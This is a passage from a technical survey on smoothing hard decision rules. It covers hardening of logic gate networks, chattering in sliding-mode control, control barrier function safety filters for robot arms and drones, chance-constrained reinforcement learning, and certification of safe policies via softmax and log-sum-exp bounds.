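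Even after one gate is chosen, a mismatch remains if the inputs are fractions. The smooth AND of 0.6 and 0.6 is 0.36, but a real AND gate accepts only 0 or 1. Kim calls this the computation gap. It disappears when the inputs are already 0 or 1, so Kim used black-and-white images to isolate the effect of gate selection.

### Three gaps

A network can pass from soft to hard without any loss and still be a poor hard network. Gerlach (2026), in *Task-Aware Discretization of Differentiable Logic Gate Networks*, makes this precise by splitting the shortfall into three parts. Let R be the average loss over the whole population of cases:

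training gap = R(trained soft network) − R(best soft network)

relaxation gap = R(best soft network) − R(best hard network)

discretisation gap = R(trained network after hardening) − R(trained soft network)

The three gaps add up to R(trained network after hardening) − R(best hard network), how far the deployed network falls short of the best hard one. The training gap is never negative. The relaxation gap is never positive, because every hard network is also a soft network with all its weight on one gate per node. The discretisation gap can have either sign.

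Suppose the best soft network has a loss of 0.25, the best hard network has a loss of 0.30, and the trained network has a loss of 0.40 both before and after hardening. The discretisation gap is zero. The training gap is 0.15 and the relaxation gap is −0.05, so the deployed network's loss is still 0.10 higher than that of the best hard network.

#### Confident nodes can still fail together

Gerlach proves that hardening can raise the loss even when every node strongly prefers one gate. Suppose each of 100 nodes has 99% of its weight on "always 0" and 1% on "always 1", and the network outputs 0.64 times their sum. The soft nodes sum to 1, so the output is 0.64. If 64% of cases are positive and the loss is the squared error, this is the best constant output. Hardening sets every node to 0, so the output drops to 0 and the loss rises by 0.64² ≈ 0.41. A hard network with exactly one node set to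 1 would have the same loss as the soft network.

With 10,000 nodes at 0.01% each, every node has higher confidence, but the total shortfall is the same. The whole shortfall in this example is a discretisation gap, so the example shows that high confidence at each node doesn't guarantee a small gap. It doesn't apply to networks whose gap is zero. A safety score that adds up many faint signals could fail in this way, because each signal is weak enough to be rounded to zero.

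Gerlach also found, in CIFAR-10 networks, that a node's confidence is a poor guide to how much hardening it will change the loss. Uncertainty was at best moderately correlated with that change, with layer averages between 0.02 and 0.45. Multiplying the slope of the loss at the node's output by the change in output that hardening would cause gave a better predictor, with correlations between 0.58 and 0.99. Ordinary training already computes the slope. The predictor works because hardening a node to its preferred gate usually changes the output very little. When Gerlach used it to search all 16 gates for a better one, it became unreliable because it tended to pick gates that changed the output a lot, and the slope is a poor guide to the effect of large changes.

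#### Accuracy after hardening

Gerlach then compared several ways of getting to a hard network. The table gives CIFAR-10 test accuracy after hardening for two network designs in two sizes:

| Method | Compact-S | Compact-M | TreeLogicNet-S | TreeLogicNet-M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture to the end, then harden | 64.6% | 67.7% | 59.3% | 70.5% |
| CAGE | 63.3% | 68.2% | 60.0% | 71.1% |
| Fix all gates at once, partway through | 66.4% | 69.3% | 60.5% | 71.2% |
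| Fix gates gradually, by predicted effect | 66.3% | 69.3% | 60.8% | 71.3% |

On Compact-S, CAGE did worse than a plain mixture hardened at the end, even though its hard forward pass is meant to avoid a gap. Fixing gates partway through training beat the plain mixture on all four networks. Fixing them gradually was no better overall than fixing them all at once, so most of the benefit seems to come from letting the network train while some of its computation is already hard.

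#### Deep networks with no gap at all

*On the Depth Scalability of Logic Gate Networks* (An, Kim and colleagues, 2026) shows that accuracy can fall as layers are added even when the discretisation gap is zero by construction. Each node uses a straight-through estimator without noise, so training runs the same circuit as deployment. With random wiring and 12,000 nodes per layer, CIFAR-10 accuracy fell from 50.6% with 4 layers to 47.9% with 150.

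An and colleagues trace the decline to the wiring. In a deep random network, almost every early node influences almost every final node, so the training signals from different outputs fade or cancel before they reach the early nodes. In their alternative design, each node reads one bit from the node directly before it and one bit from the original image, so every final node has its own chain. With this design, accuracy rose with depth, from 53.6% to 56.5%. In one trained network, 88.4% of the nodes passed on the bit from their chain unchanged, and most of the rest combined it with a bit from the image. The two designs have the same number of gates at each depth, so the difference in accuracy comes from how well training can use them. In Gerlach's terms, a hard forward pass removes the discretisation gap but leaves a large training gap.

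### Decisions that change while accuracy does not

For a safety gate, average accuracy can hide the decisions that matter. On MNIST, hardening lowered accuracy by 0.17 percentage points, a net loss of about 17 correct answers on the 10,000 test images. The soft networks made about 167 errors and the hard ones about 184. If all these errors were on different images, hardening turned 184 right answers into wrong ones and 167 wrong answers into right ones. Anywhere from about 17 to 351 images could therefore have changed between right and wrong. On CIFAR-10, where each form is wrong about half the time, the averages allow almost any number of changes.

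The same can happen with a filter. Suppose a test set has 950 harmless prompts and 50 harmful ones:

| | Harmful prompts allowed | Harmless prompts blocked | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft network | 2 | 18 | 98% |
| Hardened network | 12 | 8 | 98% |

Accuracy is identical, but the share of harmful prompts that get through has risen from 4% to 24%.

If hardening moves no prompt's score by more than d, it can change decisions only for prompts whose soft scores lie within d of the threshold. A designer can therefore estimate the risk by measuring how far the scores move and how many prompts lie within that distance of the threshold. The comparison should use prompts not used in training, since the CIFAR-10 networks had no gap on their training images. It should also count newly allowed and newly refused prompts separately, because refusing a recipe does not make up for allowing an attack.

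Training with a hard forward pass avoids the switch from soft to hard, so test results apply to the gate that will run. But the straight-through estimator can keep pushing a prompt's score back and forth across the threshold, so the decision can still change from one saved version of the model to the next. *Learning Programs as Neural Networks for Generalization and Reuse* adds a penalty late in training for inputs to the sign function that lie too close to zero, and runs all its checks on the hard network. The penalty was designed for a different purpose, but it is a possible remedy here because a filter trained with it would have fewer prompts near its threshold, at least among prompts that resemble its training data.

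## Robots with smoothed collision limits and smooth safety filters

In robotics, a hard rule can cause trouble even when it makes the right decision every time. A motor that follows a yes-or-no rule has to reverse at full power whenever the decision changes, and near a threshold it changes constantly. Control engineers therefore often keep the smooth curve when the robot is in use. Robotics is the best case for smoothness because the smooth rule can work better than the hard one it replaces.

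### Chattering and the boundary layer

Suppose a drone should hover on a line while a steady wind pushes it sideways. Let x be its distance past the line, d the speed at which the wind would carry it, and k the greatest speed at which the controller can push back. A hard rule always pushes back at full strength:

x′ = d − k·sgn(x),

where x′ is the rate at which x changes. With k = 1 and d = 0.5, the drone returns to the line at speed 0.5 from one side and 1.5 from the other. It then stays there, and the same holds for any wind weaker than k. The controller doesn't need to measure the wind. In theory it switches infinitely fast and pushes against the wind 75% of the time, so its average push is exactly 0.5.

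A real controller acts at intervals. If it acts every 0.01 units of time, the drone drifts 0.005 one way in each of three steps, jumps 0.015 back, and repeats. Its position hardly changes, but the command keeps flipping between full left and full right. Engineers call this chattering. *Aerial Assistive Payload Transportation Using Quadrotor UAVs with Nonsingular Fast Terminal SMC* (2024) lists mechanical wear, instability and poor motor performance among its effects. In *Fast Finite-Time Sliding Mode Control for Chattering-Free Trajectory Tracking of Robotic Manipulators* (2025), it appears as sharp changes in the angular velocity of robot arms. Both papers propose replacing the sign function with tanh.

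Bessa (2008), in *A remark on the boundedness and convergence properties*, credits the standard remedy to a 1984 paper by Slotine. The controller keeps pushing at full strength far from the line but reduces its push inside a thin boundary layer around it. The drone then comes to rest where the reduced push balances the wind. For tanh(nx) and the square-root curve, these resting points are

x = arctanh(d/k)/n and x = ε(d/k)/√(1 − (d/k)²).

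With k = 1, n = 10 and ε = 0.1, the drone settles at these distances from the line:

| Wind d | Hard rule (ideal) | tanh(10x) | x/√(x² + 0.01) | Straight ramp of slope 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.055 | 0.058 | 0.050 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.090 |
| 0.99 | 0 | 0.26 | 0.70 | 0.099 |
| 0.999 | 0 | 0.38 | 2.23 | 0.0999 |

Both smooth curves guarantee only that the drone stays within a band around the line, rather than at the line, and the band grows without limit as the wind approaches k. The drone also recovers more slowly from a small extra push when the wind is stronger. At a wind of d = 0.99, it needs about 5 units of time to undo most of the displacement with tanh and about 36 with the square-root curve, compared with less than 0.2 for either at d = 0.5.

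The ramp does best because it reaches full strength at x = 0.1, so no wind weaker than k can hold the drone beyond that point. Its flat ends would stop gradient descent, but this controller isn't being trained. The square-root curve approaches its limits slowly, which helps in training but is a handicap here.

Bessa proves the general version of this guarantee. The system reaches the boundary layer in finite time and then converges to a region whose size is proportional to the layer's thickness φ. For a robot controlled through its acceleration, the position error ends up at most φ/λ, where λ sets how strongly the controller weighs position against velocity. The proof requires the smooth curve to equal the sign function outside the layer. Bessa lists tanh(s/φ) as a common choice, but it reaches only 0.76 at the layer's edge. Increasing the controller's strength by 31% makes up for this, while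 the square-root curve needs a 41% increase.

If the line is a wall rather than a target, a drone that comes to rest even slightly off it may be on the wrong side. The designer can move the target slightly inside the safe region. With tanh, a shift of 0.055 is enough for winds up to 0.5, but winds up to 0.99 require a shift of 0.26.

#### How much smoothing a motor needs

A sharper curve gives a narrower band, but the drone chatters again if the controller acts too slowly. With no wind and k = 1, the drone starts to oscillate under tanh(nx) when n exceeds 2/Δt, where Δt is the time between actions. At Δt = 0.01, the limit is 200. With n = 100 and a wind of 0.5, the drone rests at 0.0055, which is closer to the line than the hard rule's largest excursion of 0.015. Smoothing therefore need not reduce precision if n suits the controller's speed.

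Muñoz-Vázquez and Sánchez-Torres (2026), in *A Fair Comparison of Sliding-Mode and Immersion-and-Invariance Observers*, tie the width of the curve to Δt in the same way. They simulated a motor-driven pendulum whose controller relies on an observer, a program that estimates the pendulum's speed from its measured angle. The observer corrects its estimate using the sign of its error. Replacing that sign with tanh cut the control energy by a factor of 1.4 to 2.9 and left the squared tracking error unchanged to four digits. The factor was smaller when the controller acted ten times as often, falling from 2.9 to 1.8 in one setting, because the hard sign then chattered less.

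In a harder simulation, the observer started from the wrong speed and had almost no information about friction. The squared tracking error was 19% higher with tanh than with the sign function, but the control energy was 31% lower.

Muñoz-Vázquez and Sánchez-Torres also ran the hard sign on a $60 motor at 500 actions per second and heard no chattering. The motor's winding and gearbox averaged out the rapid switching before it reached the shaft. They did not run the tanh version on this motor, so the test shows that a hard sign can work well but doesn't show whether it beats a smooth one. They attribute the lack of chattering to a correction strength just large enough for the disturbance. An earlier study that reported chattering had used 22 to 105 times the recommended strength.

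This advice suits the hard rule better than the smooth one. For winds up to 0.5, a hard controller with k = 0.51 chatters less than one with k = 1. With tanh(10x), lowering k from 1 to 0.51 moves the resting point from 0.055 to 0.23, because the wind is now close to the controller's limit. An engineer who softens a well-tuned hard controller therefore also has to increase k.

### A safety filter with a smooth margin

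The hovering controller has only one job. Most robots have a task to do, such as carrying a bag, and a separate safety filter that changes an action only when it could lead to harm. Two functions usually define such a filter. The margin function ℓ(s) is positive if the robot's current state s is acceptable and negative if it is already a failure, such as a collision. The value function V(s) looks further ahead:

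V(s) = min{ ℓ(s), max over actions a of V(next state) }.

V(s) is the lowest margin the robot will have if it acts as safely as possible from now on. A car one metre from a wall has a positive margin, but V is negative if the car is moving too fast to stop before the wall.

The simplest filter is a hard gate. It allows the planned action if the value after that action is at least some small ε, and otherwise hands control to a backup policy that only tries to stay safe. A control barrier function allows a more gradual filter. It picks the action closest to the planned one that satisfies

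V(next state) ≥ αV(s), with 0 ≤ α < 1.

With α = 0.8, V can fall by at most a fifth of its current value at each step, so it can approach zero but never cross it.

#### Why a steep margin filters poorly

Suppose a robot can move up to 0.1 per step towards a wall and can stop at once, and the margin V is its distance x to the wall. With α = 0.8, a robot at x = 0.5 may take one full step to 0.4, and the filter then shortens its steps, to 0.32, 0.256 and so on. If the margin is instead tanh(50x), which is almost 1 everywhere except close to the wall, the filter allows full steps to 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, then abruptly shortens the next one so that it ends at x ≈ 0.022.

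Both margins have the same sign everywhere and give the same set of safe states, so a filter that uses only the sign of V would behave the same with either. But the control barrier function also uses the size of V, and the steep curve removes most of that information.

*How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) describes this problem in robots that work from camera images. A learned model compresses the images into a list of numbers, the latent state, and predicts how it will change. People label each image as a failure or not, because a failure such as spilled sweets is hard to define with a formula. The earlier method trained the margin as a classifier to output at least 0.75 for safe images and at most −0.75 for failures. The images just before and just after a spill can look almost the same, so the margin has to change by at least 1.5 over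 a very short distance.

To smooth it, Nakamura and colleagues add a gradient penalty to the training loss:

(‖∇ℓ(z)‖ − β)²,

where ‖∇ℓ(z)‖ is the steepness of the margin at latent state z. They evaluate the penalty at random points on straight lines between safe and failed states. It pushes the steepness towards a small target β from both directions, so it discourages flat stretches as well as jumps. A second term raises the average margin of safe states and lowers that of failures. A third uses the labels to keep the zero point in the right place. The method needs no extra labels.

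They support this design with a theorem. If the margin's slope is at most L_ℓ, the slope of the value function is at most

L_ℓ · max{ 1, (1 − γ)/(1 − γL_f) },

where γ is a discount on future steps and L_f limits how much one step can spread nearby states apart. A smooth margin therefore guarantees a smooth value function. The theorem doesn't prove the converse, that a steep margin must give a steep value function, although Nakamura and colleagues describe it that way. It also requires γL_f < 1. With their γ of 0.995, one step may increase the distance between two states by at most about 0.5%, which is unlikely to hold when a gripper touches a bag. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that the assumptions may fail in latent spaces and that contact can make the bound weak.

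They also change the training data. The usual training method mostly explores the backup policy's own cautious actions, so it estimates the value of other actions poorly. They therefore take half the training runs from the task policy, whose actions the filter will have to evaluate.

#### Results in simulation and on a robot arm

The simulated test was a car steering between two round obstacles. The gradient penalty reduced the largest one-step change in the margin from 1.2 to 0.17. The next table shows how far each filter moved the steering command when it intervened, over 100 runs:

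| Margin | Filter | Average change to the action | Runs without a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | – | 41% |
| Steep | Hard switch | 1.5 | 97% |
| Steep | Barrier function, α = 0.95 | 1.3 | 97% |
| Smooth | Hard switch | 2.0 | 100% |
| Smooth | Barrier function, α = 0.95 | 1.1 | 100% |

Nakamura and colleagues report a 45% reduction in the average change to actions, from 2.0 to 1.1. But smoothing the margin had made the hard switch more abrupt, and the reduction is only 27% compared with the switch on the steep margin. With α = 0.7, the barrier filter changed actions by 1.3 on average for both margins. Raising α to 0.95 helped only with the smooth margin, as the wall example would suggest. The averages also don't show how often each filter intervened, so a filter that makes many small corrections looks gentler than one that makes a few large ones.

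Smoothing raised the share of states wrongly classified as safe, the more dangerous error, from 0.63% to 1.0%, while the share wrongly classified as unsafe fell from 2.5% to 0.6%. About one state in seven was a failure, so the share of failures classified as safe rose from about 5% to about 7%. The smooth filters still had no collisions, perhaps because they required a value above 0.2 rather than above 0. The difference between three collisions in 100 runs and none could also be due to chance.

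On hardware, a robot arm had to lift an open bag of sweets without spilling them. Its task policy had learned from both safe and unsafe demonstrations. Each filter had 20 trials from each of three starting positions:

| Filter | Spilled | Stalled | Lifted safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 0% | 38% |
| Hard switch, smooth margin | 0% | 62% | 38% |
| Barrier function, steep margin | 0% | 62% | 38% |
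| Barrier function, smooth margin | 0% | 20% | 80% |

All three filters prevented every spill in 60 trials each, though a true spill rate of up to about 5% is still consistent with this. The smooth margin helped the robot finish its task. When the arm reached for the wrong end of the bag, the hard switch stopped it, and it usually stayed stuck. The barrier filter with the smooth margin instead steered the arm towards a safe grasp, and the robot succeeded in all 20 trials from the starting position where the unfiltered policy always spilled.

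The mixed training data also mattered. In a separate test with a scripted unsafe lift, a filter that had a smooth margin but was trained without the task policy's data allowed erratic movements, and the robot spilled in 20% of trials.

The final decision is still hard, and smoothness affects only the score used to make it. The filter samples 7,600 candidate actions in about 10 milliseconds, discards those that fail the inequality and takes the remaining one closest to the planned action. If none passes, the backup policy takes over. Nakamura and colleagues offer no formal guarantee, because the latent state, the predictions and the value function are all learned.

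### A limit on the probability of leaving the safe set

A filter adds a check to an existing policy. One can also train the policy itself to stay safe, as Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, did for a Unitree G1 humanoid and a small Crazyflie drone. Their rule is a chance constraint, a limit on the probability of an event:

P(the robot stays in the safe set for the whole episode) ≥ 1 − δ.

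With δ = 0.1, at most one episode in ten may contain a violation, however brief. Unlike the average cost limits used to train language models, this rule treats a very safe episode the same as one that barely avoids a violation.

The rule depends on a hard indicator that is 1 if every state was safe and 0 otherwise. Mestres and colleagues show that a policy gradient method can train on it without smoothing, since the method needs only the indicator's value after each episode. In practice, they found that training tended to stall, possibly because the indicator gives so little information. An episode in which the robot leans too far for one step scores 0, the same as one in which it falls over at the start.

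#### A barrier function for training

The training method, RSGF-RL, limits how fast each update may use up the remaining safety. Let V₀ be the average loss on the task, and V₁ the probability of a violation minus δ, so that a negative V₁ meets the limit. For policy weights θ, each update finds the direction ξ closest to −∇V₀ that satisfies

αV₁ + ∇V₁·ξ + (β/2)‖ξ‖² ≤ 0,

and moves the weights by hξ. The constants α and β are positive, and h is the step size. With exact values and small enough steps,

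V₁(after) ≤ (1 − αh)·V₁(before).

This is the control barrier condition again, applied to successive versions of the policy rather than successive states of the robot. If αh = 0.1, violations are limited to 10% of episodes, and the current policy has them in 4%, then V₁ = −0.06. The next version must have V₁ ≤ −0.054, which allows violations in at most 4.6% of episodes.

In reality, V₁ and the gradients are estimates from simulated episodes. Mestres and colleagues prove that with high probability, every version of the policy up to update t satisfies

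V₁(θ_t) ≤ Π_t·V₁(θ₀) + (1 − Π_t)·c,

where Π_t is the product of the factors (1 − αh) so far and c covers the bias and sampling error of the estimates. A policy that starts within the limit never exceeds it by more than c. An unsafe starting policy moves towards that level. To meet the original limit, the designer can tighten it by c.

The experiments are far from meeting the theorem's conditions, as Mestres and colleagues acknowledge. The theorem requires enough episodes per update to estimate the slope for every weight, and the network for the squatting and crawling tasks has more than 160,000 weights between its hidden layers alone. If each sampled slope lies between −1 and 1 and the whole gradient may be off by up to 0.1, each update would need more than 700 million episodes for the bound to hold over 1,000 updates with 95% probability. The experiments used 4,096 parallel simulations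 of 24 steps each.

The settings for the humanoid tasks also make the promised improvement very slow. With αh at 0.00001, the bound requires an initial violation to shrink by only about 6% over the roughly 6,000 updates of the squatting run. The drone's αh was 0.015, so its initial violation becomes negligible in the bound within a few hundred updates. The step sizes did not meet the theorem's conditions, and Mestres and colleagues have no tight estimate of the bias.

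#### The smoothed cost used in practice

Because training stalled with the whole-episode indicator, the experiments applied a penalty at every step. In the hard version, an unsafe step adds 1 − δ/N to the total penalty and a safe step subtracts δ/N, where N is the number of steps. If the average total per episode is at most zero, the expected number of unsafe steps per episode is at most δ, and so is the probability that an episode contains any unsafe step.

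This bound is one-sided. A policy that breaks the original rule in only 1% of episodes still fails a limit of δ = 0.1 if each violation lasts 50 steps, because the expected number of unsafe steps per episode is then 0.5.

The smoothed version changes only the credit for safe steps:

cost = (δ/N)(e^(−b) − 1) if the state is safe, and 1 − δ/N otherwise,

where b ≥ 0 measures how far the robot is from the boundary. For the humanoid, δ = 0.1 and N is about 500:

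| State | Hard cost | Smoothed cost |
|---|---|---|
| Safe, b very large | −0.0002 | −0.0002 |
| Safe, b = 1 | −0.0002 | −0.00013 |
| Safe, b = 0 | −0.0002 | 0 |
| Unsafe | 0.9998 | 0.9998 |

The smoothing keeps the jump at the boundary. It never lowers a cost, so the smoothed limit still implies the hard one, and it rewards the robot for keeping its distance. It also makes the limit stricter. A robot that always stays at b = 0.1 gets only 9.5% of the full credit, which tightens a 10% limit to about 1%. Very safe behaviour can't offset many violations, since a single unsafe step uses up the full credit of ten episodes.

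The smooth part is only about 1/5,000 the size of the jump, so most of the improvement over the stalled version may come from penalizing each step separately, which distinguishes short violations from long ones. Mestres and colleagues say that combining the smoothed cost with a discount on later steps worked better, but they don't report a test that separates the two effects. For the drone, the smooth part also adds information, because it depends partly on the clearance predicted for the next half second. A drone heading for an obstacle therefore scores worse before it gets close.

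The discount weakens the guarantee much more than the smoothing does. With a discount factor γ, the bound on the probability of a violation becomes δκ, where

κ = (1 − γ^N)/(N(1 − γ)γ^(N−1)).

With γ = 0.99 and N = 500, κ is about 30, so a limit of 10% only bounds the probability at 300%, which is no constraint. For the drone, with about 1,000 steps, κ is roughly 2,300. κ is large because discounting gives almost no weight to a violation in the last second of an episode. Dividing δ/N by κ would restore the guarantee but make the limit 30 or 2,300 times stricter.

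#### What the robots did

The humanoid learned to walk while keeping its balance within set limits, to squat without lowering its base below 0.4 metres, and to crawl with its base and head no higher than 0.2 metres. In simulations with five random seeds each, RSGF-RL violated these limits much less often than PPO, a standard policy-gradient method with no safety limit. Its walking policy eventually earned a reward similar to PPO's. On the squatting task, RSGF-RL was also safer than two established methods for training under average cost limits.

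PPO with a penalty for unsafe behaviour did about as well as RSGF-RL on squatting when the penalty's weight was well chosen. The advantage of RSGF-RL is then mainly that the designer doesn't have to search for that weight. However, RSGF-RL has its own settings, and one of them, α, was 5,000 times larger for the drone than for the humanoid. Mestres and colleagues say the drone's settings needed little tuning.

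The policies ran on the real robots without further training. The humanoid kept to its height limits while squatting and crawling, whereas the PPO policies broke them. The drone avoided approaching obstacles and stayed inside its arena. These demonstrations have no trial counts, so they do not show whether the violation rate on hardware is below the limits of 10% and 5%. No filter runs at deployment, and nothing checks individual actions.

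### Soft training with a hard filter

In *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions*, Kushwaha and Biron (2026) recommend using soft penalties while the robot learns and a hard filter when it acts. Among the studies they reviewed with similar tasks, hard filters usually brought violations to zero or nearly zero during deployment, while policies trained only with soft penalties violated the rules 1–10% of the time. Kushwaha and Biron caution that the studies differ too much for a direct comparison.

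The humanoid and drone policies follow only the first half of this advice. A filter could prevent some of the violations that a probability limit permits, but only when a safe action exists, and there may be none once a humanoid has started to fall. Kushwaha and Biron describe the same problem for hard filters in general, along with deadlock, where the robot stops because its goal and its safety limit conflict.

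The arm with the bag of sweets fits the advice better, since its margin was smoothed in training and its filter applies a hard inequality. But the hard switch also fits that description, and it left the arm stalled in 62% of trials. The advice should therefore also require the hard filter to choose among actions using a score that still differs between them when they are far short of the threshold.

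A safety filter with a hard threshold is a poor match for a hovering drone. If wind constantly pushes the drone against the limit, the filter chatters, switching rapidly on and off. A boundary layer, in which the correction increases gradually, solves this, and a separate hard stop beyond the layer can handle winds too strong for the gradual correction.

The case for keeping training soft is also less clear than the recommendation suggests. Kushwaha and Biron say that soft training makes learning more efficient, but they report that hard filters during training reduced the number of samples needed by 30–60%, compared with 10–25% for soft penalties. A filter blocks unsafe actions before the robot wastes time on them. But it also restricts exploration, and it can bias the policy update because the robot executes a different action from the one the policy chose.

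A filter left out of training can push the robot into situations the policy has never seen. Nakamura and colleagues observed this with the bag. From the starting position where the policy sometimes chose a safe grasp and sometimes an unsafe one, their best filter prevented every spill, but the arm still stalled in 60% of trials. Running the filter during part of the training would let the policy practise recovering from the filter's corrections.

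## A surrogate that certifies the hard rule

A smooth surrogate can also be used to prove that a hard rule holds. *SAFEADAPT* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) uses one to retrain an agent for a new task while guaranteeing that it still avoids every known hazard of the old one. The guarantee comes from limits on the network's weights, so no filter has to check the agent's actions at deployment.

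### From a probability to a certain decision

The agent moves between states and chooses one of a few actions in each. An engineer lists the unsafe actions, those with any chance of leading directly to a hazard. A state is safety-critical if at least one of its actions is unsafe. The policy network computes a number z, called a logit, for each action, and the deployed agent always takes the action with the largest logit. The hard rule requires this action to be safe in every safety-critical state.

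Like any hard gate, this rule has no useful slope. The surrogate starts from the softmax probabilities

p_a = e^(z_a/T) / Σ_b e^(z_b/T),

where T > 0 is the temperature, and adds up the probabilities of the safe actions. Call the total S. If a state has m safe actions and

S > m/(m + 1),

then its most probable action is safe.

This holds because the m safe actions have an average probability of S/m, which is above 1/(m + 1), so at least one of them is above 1/(m + 1). The unsafe actions share the remaining 1 − S, which is below 1/(m + 1), so each of them is also below 1/(m + 1). The most probable action is therefore safe. Dividing all the logits by the same positive T does not change their order, so a proof at one temperature shows that the agent's top action is safe at every temperature.

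With two safe actions, the threshold is 2/3. If S = 0.70, the more probable safe action has a probability of at least 0.35, while no unsafe action can have more than 0.30. A lower threshold would not work. If the safe actions have probabilities of 0.33 each and one unsafe action has 0.34, S is 0.66 and the agent takes the unsafe action.

The converse is false. If one safe action has a probability of 0.4 and two unsafe ones have 0.3 each, S is below the threshold of 1/2 but the top action is safe. A low S therefore does not show whether the top action is safe, as Anisimov and colleagues explain in their text. Their formula for this case reads as if a low S implied an unsafe action, but it may be missing the slash from a "does not imply" arrow.

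Anisimov and colleagues also prove a test for unsafe policies. If a state has u unsafe actions and S is below 1/(u + 1), the top action is unsafe. For a state with four actions, the two tests give these limits:

| Safe actions | Top action certainly unsafe if S is below | Top action certainly safe if S is above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.75 |

Between the limits, raising S can make the policy worse. For example, a policy might give two safe actions probabilities of 0.45 and 0.15, and an unsafe one 0.40. If training changes these to 0.38, 0.23 and 0.39, S rises from 0.60 to 0.61, but the unsafe action becomes the top one because the leading safe action lost probability to the other safe action. Maximising S can therefore break the rule during training, but keeping S above the threshold prevents this.

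Anisimov and colleagues cover all critical states at once by requiring the smallest S to exceed M/(M + 1), where M is the largest number of safe actions in any critical state. With the smallest value, unlike an average, a very safe state can't compensate for a dangerous one. But the single threshold is stricter than necessary for states with fewer than M safe actions. If M is 3, S must exceed 0.75 even in a state with only one safe action, where exceeding 0.50 would be enough.

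### The log-sum-exp bound

A closely related bound is the one given earlier for the largest moderation score. Control engineers use it to combine several safety limits into one smooth function. Suppose a system must keep N quantities h₁ to h_N at or below 1. This is a limit on their maximum, whose graph has a corner wherever a different quantity becomes the largest. Liu and Fitzsimmons (2025), in *Computing Control Lyapunov-Barrier Functions*, replace the maximum with

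h_smooth = (1/τ) log(e^(τh₁) + … + e^(τh_N)),

where τ is the sharpness. The sum is at least as large as its largest term and at most N times that term. Taking logarithms and dividing by τ gives

h_max ≤ h_smooth ≤ h_max + (log N)/τ.

A system that keeps h_smooth at or below 1 therefore obeys all N limits, and the right-hand side bounds how conservative this rule is. One of Liu and Fitzsimmons's examples has five limits, so the smooth value can exceed the true maximum by up to 1.07 at τ = 1.5 and by up to 0.36 at τ = 4.5. At the higher τ, every state whose true maximum is below 0.64 is sure to pass.

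A state that passes obeys the limits now, but the controller must also be able to keep the system within them. Liu and Fitzsimmons check this separately with a solver that searches for counterexamples. In one example the smooth region failed this check, and they cut slices off it until the solver found no more counterexamples.

The error is in the safe direction only if the rule requires every limit to hold. *Barrier-State-Based Safe Navigation in Complex Environments Using Look-Ahead Safety Corridors* (2026) also covers the case where a position is safe if it lies inside at least one of several regions. Suppose a robot is 0.05 outside each of two regions, a margin of −0.05 in each. With τ = 10, the formula above gives a combined margin of about +0.02, which wrongly counts the robot as inside. Subtracting (log N)/τ ensures that the result never exceeds the true maximum, and here it brings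 the margin back to −0.05.

The threshold in SafeAdapt follows from the same two inequalities. Let a be the largest safe logit and b the largest unsafe one. The hard rule is a > b. The log-sum-exp bound, with 1/T as the sharpness, gives a value that a cannot fall below and one that b cannot exceed:

a ≥ T log(Σ e^(z/T) over safe actions) − T log m,

b ≤ T log(Σ e^(z/T) over unsafe actions).

If the right-hand side for a is larger than the one for b, then a > b. Rearranging that condition gives S/(1 − S) > m, or equivalently S > m/(m + 1).

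The other half of the bound shows which safe policies the test can miss. With u unsafe actions, S passes whenever

a − b > T log(mu).

Lowering the temperature therefore allows smaller leads to pass the test. In the example with probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, the safe action leads by log(4/3) ≈ 0.29. A lead of 0.69 guarantees a pass at T = 1, but a lead of 0.23 is enough at T = 1/3. The probabilities are then about 0.54, 0.23 and 0.23, so the policy passes the threshold of 1/2. *Uniform Feasibility For Smoothed Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2025) describes the same effect for a smooth minimum, where the part of the safe region that the approximation excludes vanishes as the sharpness grows.

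### From one policy to a box of weights

The test so far covers one set of weights, and retraining changes them. Anisimov and colleagues therefore certify a whole box of weights around the original policy. If θ_i is the original value of weight i, the box contains every network whose weights satisfy

θ_i − α_i ≤ weight i ≤ θ_i + α_i.

The half-widths α_i can differ from weight to weight. *Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues, 2025) describes the method for finding them.

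A box contains infinitely many networks, so a computer can't test them one by one. Interval bound propagation instead carries a lower and an upper limit through the network. Suppose a hidden unit's value varies between 1.9 and 2.1 as the weights before it change. The weight from this unit to a safe action lies between 0.9 and 1.1, and the weight to an unsafe action lies between 0.3 and 0.5. The safe logit is then at least 0.9 × 1.9 = 1.71, and the unsafe logit is at most 0.5 × 2.1 = 1.05. At T = 1, the safe action has a probability of at least 0.659 in every network in the box, above the threshold of 1/2.

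This calculation is deliberately pessimistic. It uses 1.9 for the hidden unit in one logit and 2.1 in the other, although the unit has only one value at a time. The safe action's true lead is never below 0.76, but the intervals guarantee only 0.66. *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) attributes this kind of error to treating the parameters as independent. But the calculation takes at most about four times as much computation as running the network once, according to Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues. It also works with any activation function that never decreases, such as tanh.

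The pessimism accumulates from layer to layer. A small interval on an early weight can become a wide interval on the logits, so the search tends to keep early weights almost fixed and allow wider intervals in the last layers. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues warn that the early layers of a deep network can become effectively frozen.

#### Growing the box

Anisimov and colleagues find the half-widths by maximising the logarithm of the box's volume, Σ log α_i, while requiring the worst-case S to stay at or above the threshold. A multiplier increases the penalty when the box grows so large that the worst-case S falls below the threshold. The search needs the surrogate because it depends on how the worst-case S changes as each α_i grows.

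One can certify the final result without the surrogate by checking, for each critical state, whether some safe action's lowest possible logit is above every unsafe action's highest possible logit. This check accepts every box that passes the S test and some that fail it. Anisimov and colleagues keep the last box that meets the hard rule in full, and their Frozen Lake plots show this separation between the logits. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues likewise search with a smooth version of accuracy but certify the true accuracy.

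A smaller box can be more useful than the largest one. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues found that the best boxes for learning a new task appeared early in the search, while the volume was still growing. In a test with handwritten digits, they used examples of the new task to choose which 17.5% of the weights could move. This raised average accuracy on that task from 20% to 73%.

#### Clipping each training step

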